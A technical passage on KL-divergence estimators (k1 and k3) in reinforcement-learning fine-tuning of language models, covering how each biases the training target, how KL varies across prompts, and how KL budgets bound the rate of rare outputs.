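For k3, the first part is the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(p‖q), at each token, with the preceding text drawn from the sampler. Putting k3 in the loss therefore penalises a different divergence. Putting it in the reward gives the correct gradient minus this first part, which can push the model away from the base. In an earlier example, the base model produces output D 90% of the time and the sampler produces it once in a million. When the sampler produces D, k1 is −13.7, so subtracting k1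 from the reward gives a bonus that encourages the model to produce D again. But k3 is about 900,000, so subtracting it heavily penalises an output the model already almost never produces.

Shah and colleagues trained two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with penalties from 0.05 to 1. k1 in the reward gave better accuracy than k3 in the loss, the other stable configuration. At a penalty of 0.05, its average advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and these versions also outperformed k3 in the loss in a further test with Qwen. k1 in the reward kept its advantage when the responses came from older versions of the model, although all four configurations are biased in that setting.

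Accuracy does not show which distribution a model has approached. In these experiments, larger penalties lowered accuracy, and on a code-reasoning task the model with no penalty did best. Measurements of the Qwen checkpoints provide more direct evidence. KL(p‖q) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as expected from a penalty on that divergence, while output entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues say these differences do not directly explain the gap in accuracy.

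The change of target can be large. If a response consists of one token, training with k3 in the loss maximises E_q[r] − λ·KL(p‖q), and the best distribution is

q(y) = λ·p(y)/(ν − r(y)),

where ν is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.224, 0.045 and 0.731, while the stated target gives them 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. The result is 0.528 nats from the stated target, about the same as the untrained base model at 0.527, and more training would not bring it closer.

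This distribution is also slightly below the frontier, with a reward of 1.51 where the frontier reaches 1.56. Popular implementations of GRPO put k3 in the loss, so a similar effect may account for a small part of the gap that Monteiro Paes and colleagues found. For longer responses, the preceding text comes from the sampler, and the update need not be the gradient of any single objective. If it isn't, training may have no target distribution in the usual sense.

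### Averages over prompts

Averaging KL over prompts can hide large differences between prompts. This applies to reported figures, such as the 6.76 nats that Amini and colleagues measured, and to budgets, such as Aouad and colleagues' K. A mean of 2 nats could be 0.2 nats on 90% of prompts and 18.2 nats on the rest. A typical response would then be about 1.2 times as probable under the sampler as under the base model for the first group, and about 80 million times as probable for the second, where no practical number of base outputs would give a reliable estimate of log Z.

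KL can vary widely between prompts without anything being wrong. Maximising reward under a limit on the mean KL gives the usual target with one λ for all prompts, and that target is further from the base model on some prompts than on others. With a right-or-wrong reward and a very small λ, the target is 0.2 nats from the base where the base model is right 82% of the time, and 18.2 nats away where it is right once in 80 million attempts. But training would hardly ever find such a rare answer by chance, so in a trained model a KL of 18.2 nats is more likely to come from something else, such as a sharp narrowing of style or format.

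Uneven KL across prompts can also make a sampler look worse on a reward curve. If rewards are normal with the same standard deviation σ on every prompt, the frontier's gain at a KL of K is σ√(2K). A sampler with a KL of 2 nats on every prompt can gain 2σ. One with a KL of 0.2 nats on 90% of prompts and 18.2 on the rest has the same average KL but can gain only 0.9 × 0.63σ + 0.1 × 6.03σ ≈ 1.17σ. The second sampler could be on the frontier for each prompt and still be 41% below the averaged frontier at 2 nats. Uneven KL is therefore another possible reason for the low PPO and GRPO curves.

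The mean KL limits how many prompts can have a high KL. Because KL is never negative, a mean of 2 nats implies that at most 10% of prompts can exceed 20 nats. Also reporting the median and the KL for the highest tenth of prompts would be much more informative, but this requires several responses per prompt.

### Where a KL budget works

The first argument for KL budgets is that they take little compute to calculate. The calculation does not use the reward, log Z or samples from the target, so a flaw in any of these cannot affect the result.

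Within a single training method, KL is also a useful measure of progress. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward changed smoothly with KL for each method, and language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL. Varying the KL penalty in PPO had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier or later. A developer who has used human ratings to find where quality peaks can therefore reuse that KL as a budget for runs with the same base model, prompts, reward model, training method, KL estimator and decoding settings.

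The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Their experiments used from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a range over which the logarithm roughly doubles. They varied the proxy's data but did not train the language model, so the rule is untested for PPO and similar methods.

The best argument for a budget is that it limits how often the sampler can do things that the base model rarely does. Suppose some kind of response has probability ε under the base and s under the sampler. By data processing,

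s·log(s/ε) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL(q‖p).

This holds for every kind of response, including harmful ones that nobody has thought to test for. If the base produces a kind of response once in a million times, a sampler within 0.2 nats can produce it at most 2.2% of the time, and a sampler within 2 nats at most 18% of the time. Above 13.8 nats, the sampler could produce it every time. The bound also holds for averages over prompts, so a mean KL of 2 nats keeps the average frequency below 18% even if the sampler always produces that kind of response on a few prompts.

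A similar bound covers average scores. Aminian and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that soft best-of-N can raise the average of a reward between 0 and R_max by at most R_max·√(KL/2). The same argument applies to any sampler and any bounded score. At 0.02 nats, the average can change by at most a tenth of the score's range. At 2 nats the limit is the whole range, so the bound rules nothing out. Published reward curves often extend to 8 or 10 nats, where neither bound rules out much.

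Both bounds require the true KL of the sampler that users receive, or an upper limit on it. If the logged KL is 14.0 nats but the true KL is 23.0, as in the earlier example with summed k3, the model would appear to be within a 15-nat budget that it had actually exceeded by 8 nats.
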